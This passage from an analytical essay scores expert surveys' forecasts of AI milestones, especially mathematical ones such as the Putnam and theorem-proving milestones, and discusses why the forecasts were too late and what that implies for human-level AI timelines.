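| Task | 50% year in the 2016 survey | Done by February 2023, according to Levermore |
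|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Yes |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 2024 | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | Yes |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | No |
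| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | No |
| Putnam milestone | 2050 | No |
| Theorem milestone | 2059 | No |

Respondents expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it reached the Putnam milestone. If AI could not fold laundry to the survey's standard in February 2023, the real gap was less than three years. A lab might have been able to build a laundry robot earlier if it had tried, but the 28-year gap would be right only if a lab could have done so in 1997. For LEGO assembly, the expected gap was 25 years, and the real one was also less than three.

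The forecasts of the overall pace, by contrast, were about right up to 2023. Levermore estimated that respondents had expected AI to achieve about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and he counted ten that it had achieved. Some of those judgments were close calls, and his 90% interval for the true number was 7 to 15.

To score the forecasts, Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing and looked 5.5 years ahead, allowing another year because a feasible task may take a lab up to a year. He rounded down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. He rounded chances below 10% up to 10%. The average Brier score was 0.19 at first, and 0.21 after he changed his mind about two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining moves in games.

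Levermore then scored altered versions of the forecasts. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and dividing by 1.5 raised it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks gave 0.31. He concluded that the respondents had been fairly accurate, and slightly better than chance at telling which areas would progress fastest.

That second conclusion is too favorable to the respondents. Someone who expected nine successes but did not know which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The respondents' knowledge of individual tasks improved the score by about 0.01 on this measure, although the rounding counted against them.

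Six tasks that AI achieved despite the researchers' rounded forecast of only 10% accounted for more than two thirds of the total penalty, and five of the six involved language or code. Of the seven tasks with a rounded forecast of 50%, AI had failed at four: three computer games and the laundry task. Levermore likewise found that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly than expected in games and robotics.

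In this early test, the two mathematical forecasts each scored 0.01, the best score that Levermore's rounding allowed. Forecasts of distant events look good in the early years, and less than three years later one of these two turned out to be among the worst.

Later respondents corrected the mathematical dates in the right direction. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and found that 15 forecasts had moved later and three earlier. The three must be the Putnam milestone, the theorem milestone and the bestseller, because the published dates for each moved at least 14 years earlier. For many of the other tasks, the date forecast in 2016 had passed or was close, so any task that AI had not achieved needed a later date. By 2023 respondents had therefore narrowed the gap between their forecasts for mathematics and for the physical tasks, but not by enough.

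### Other forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the Millennium problems only a year before AI solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. This is an easier test than the open-problem milestone because it allows human help.

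*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% or more by 2040 and a quarter gave 30% or less. Given the Navier–Stokes proof, a forecast of 81% has a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% has a score of 0.49. But even the optimists may not have expected such a proof so soon. If the chance is the same every year, 81% by 2040 implies about 10% in the first year, and 30% implies about 2%.

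Forecasts for a single year can be much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents correctly predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be about 40%. Forecasters can extend a trend in benchmark scores, but they have no comparable measure of how close a system is to solving an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

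### Why the mathematical dates were too late

Small samples cannot be the main reason for the errors. Each of the two 2016 dates came from only a few dozen people, so chance could have put either one off by years. But the 2023 samples were several times larger, and the forecast for solving a famous problem was still 24 years too late.

The wording of the questions does not fully explain the errors. Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent expected AI to achieve either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on the framing. Under both framings, the median forecast was longer than ten years for four tasks: the two mathematical ones, writing a bestseller, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text. The framing changed the dates a great deal, but it does not explain why mathematics came near the end of the list. Even under the framing that usually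 gives earlier dates, respondents put the Putnam milestone 35 years away.

Another known weakness of expert surveys would have had the opposite effect, making the dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that these surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If that happened here, the researchers who didn't take part would have given even later dates.

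A lack of forecasting skill is a more plausible cause. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were experts in AI rather than forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often predicted poorly. In their 2017 paper on the first survey, they gave two reasons for hope: technical progress has been fairly regular over long periods in many fields, and averaging many people's guesses tends to cancel out individual mistakes. Averaging doesn't help, though, when most people make the same mistake.

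Respondents may also have known too little mathematics to judge these tasks. No comparable survey of mathematicians is available to test this, but knowing how hard a proof is for a person may not help much in predicting how hard it is for a machine. The respondents already seem to have relied on human difficulty. They put contest problems that defeat most students near the end of the list and laundry, which almost anyone can fold, near the beginning. Roboticists have long known that human difficulty is a poor guide, because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. They call this Moravec's paradox.

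The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 did little to change respondents' forecasts about theorems. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the trimmed average of the times they gave for a 50% chance of AI writing a bestseller fell by 6.1 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.7. The average for the theorem milestone barely moved, with an interval of about seven years in each direction. Respondents apparently saw proving theorems as a different ability from writing fluently.

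The way developers train models probably explains part of what the researchers missed. A computer can check many mathematical answers, and any proof written in Lean, without a person reading them. Developers can therefore have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Code is also easy to check, and coding progressed faster than expected too. A laundry robot has to handle real clothes in real time, which limits how many attempts it can make.

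Checkable answers explain only some of the errors. AI was slower at games than respondents expected, even though games have clear results, but several of the game tasks limited practice. The AI had to learn Atari games in 20 minutes, or Go from no more games than a human champion plays. The quick progress on essays and open-ended answers is harder to explain, because a program cannot easily mark them, so general progress in language models must have mattered as well.

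The respondents in 2016 had a hint that practice on a huge scale could work. According to the survey's Go question, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. But they would still have had to foresee that developers could do something similar with proofs.

### How much weight the surveys deserve

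AI Impacts has never presented the dates as precise predictions. In its *FAQ* on survey methods, Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and that readers should treat them as "rough estimates". She defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to guess what a technology will do whether they regulate it or rush it, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding.

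Grace and colleagues recommend combining the surveys with other evidence, such as trends in performance, economic models, and forecasts by professionals and markets. The errors about mathematics are another reason to do this. Someone who used the survey's date of 2045 and allowed for random error around it would still have planned for the wrong decade. Comparing the survey with recent benchmark results would at least have shown that AI was improving at mathematics much faster than that date implied.

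### What follows for human-level AI

In the 2016 survey, respondents forecast the theorem milestone for 2059 and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for 2061. In the 2023 survey, respondents forecast 2045 and 2047, again just two years apart. AI can now prove publishable theorems when people choose the problems, about two decades earlier than the 2023 survey forecast. One possible inference is that HLMI will also come much sooner than respondents said.

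There is a good argument for this. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If $T_i$ is the date when machines can first do task $i$ that well, then

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

Respondents put theorem proving so close to HLMI that they seem to have considered it one of the last obstacles, and AI has now overcome most of that obstacle. They may also have overestimated the difficulty of other intellectual work, such as researching and writing a good machine learning paper. If AI can do that much sooner than they expected, it could speed up its own development, including in areas where progress has been slow, such as robotics. The median answer in 2023 was that there is an "about even chance" that an argument for such a feedback loop is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could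 become more than ten times faster within five years.

The other reading is that research mathematics needed less general ability than respondents assumed. The formula supports this reading too, because a maximum depends on the slowest task. Early success in mathematics cannot bring HLMI forward if machines still have to learn to wire a house, which respondents in 2023 expected to take 17 years. Unlike the theorem milestone, HLMI also depends on cost, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes.

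The closeness of the two dates may also be weaker evidence than it seems that respondents used theorem proving as a guide to HLMI. If they had, their forecasts for the two should have moved together. Between 2022 and 2023, the average time they gave for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), while their average for the theorem milestone hardly changed.

It is unclear which forecast of human-level AI to correct. In the 2023 survey, the forecast year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Adamczewski combined the two questions and got 2073. Subtracting the 19-year error in the theorem forecast would change these dates to 2028, 2097 and 2054, which would still leave up to 69 years between them.

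The 2047 date is still more likely to be too late than too early. Respondents badly overestimated the difficulty of a task they had placed among the hardest, and nothing in the mathematical results suggests an error in the opposite direction. How much too late the date is depends on the remaining tasks. Two of the 2023 forecasts will help to show this, 2042 for writing a good machine learning paper and 2040 for wiring a house. If AI writes good papers long before 2042 but cannot wire a house until about 2040, respondents mainly overestimated the difficulty of intellectual work, and physical work will delay HLMI. If AI does both early, respondents underestimated it much more generally.
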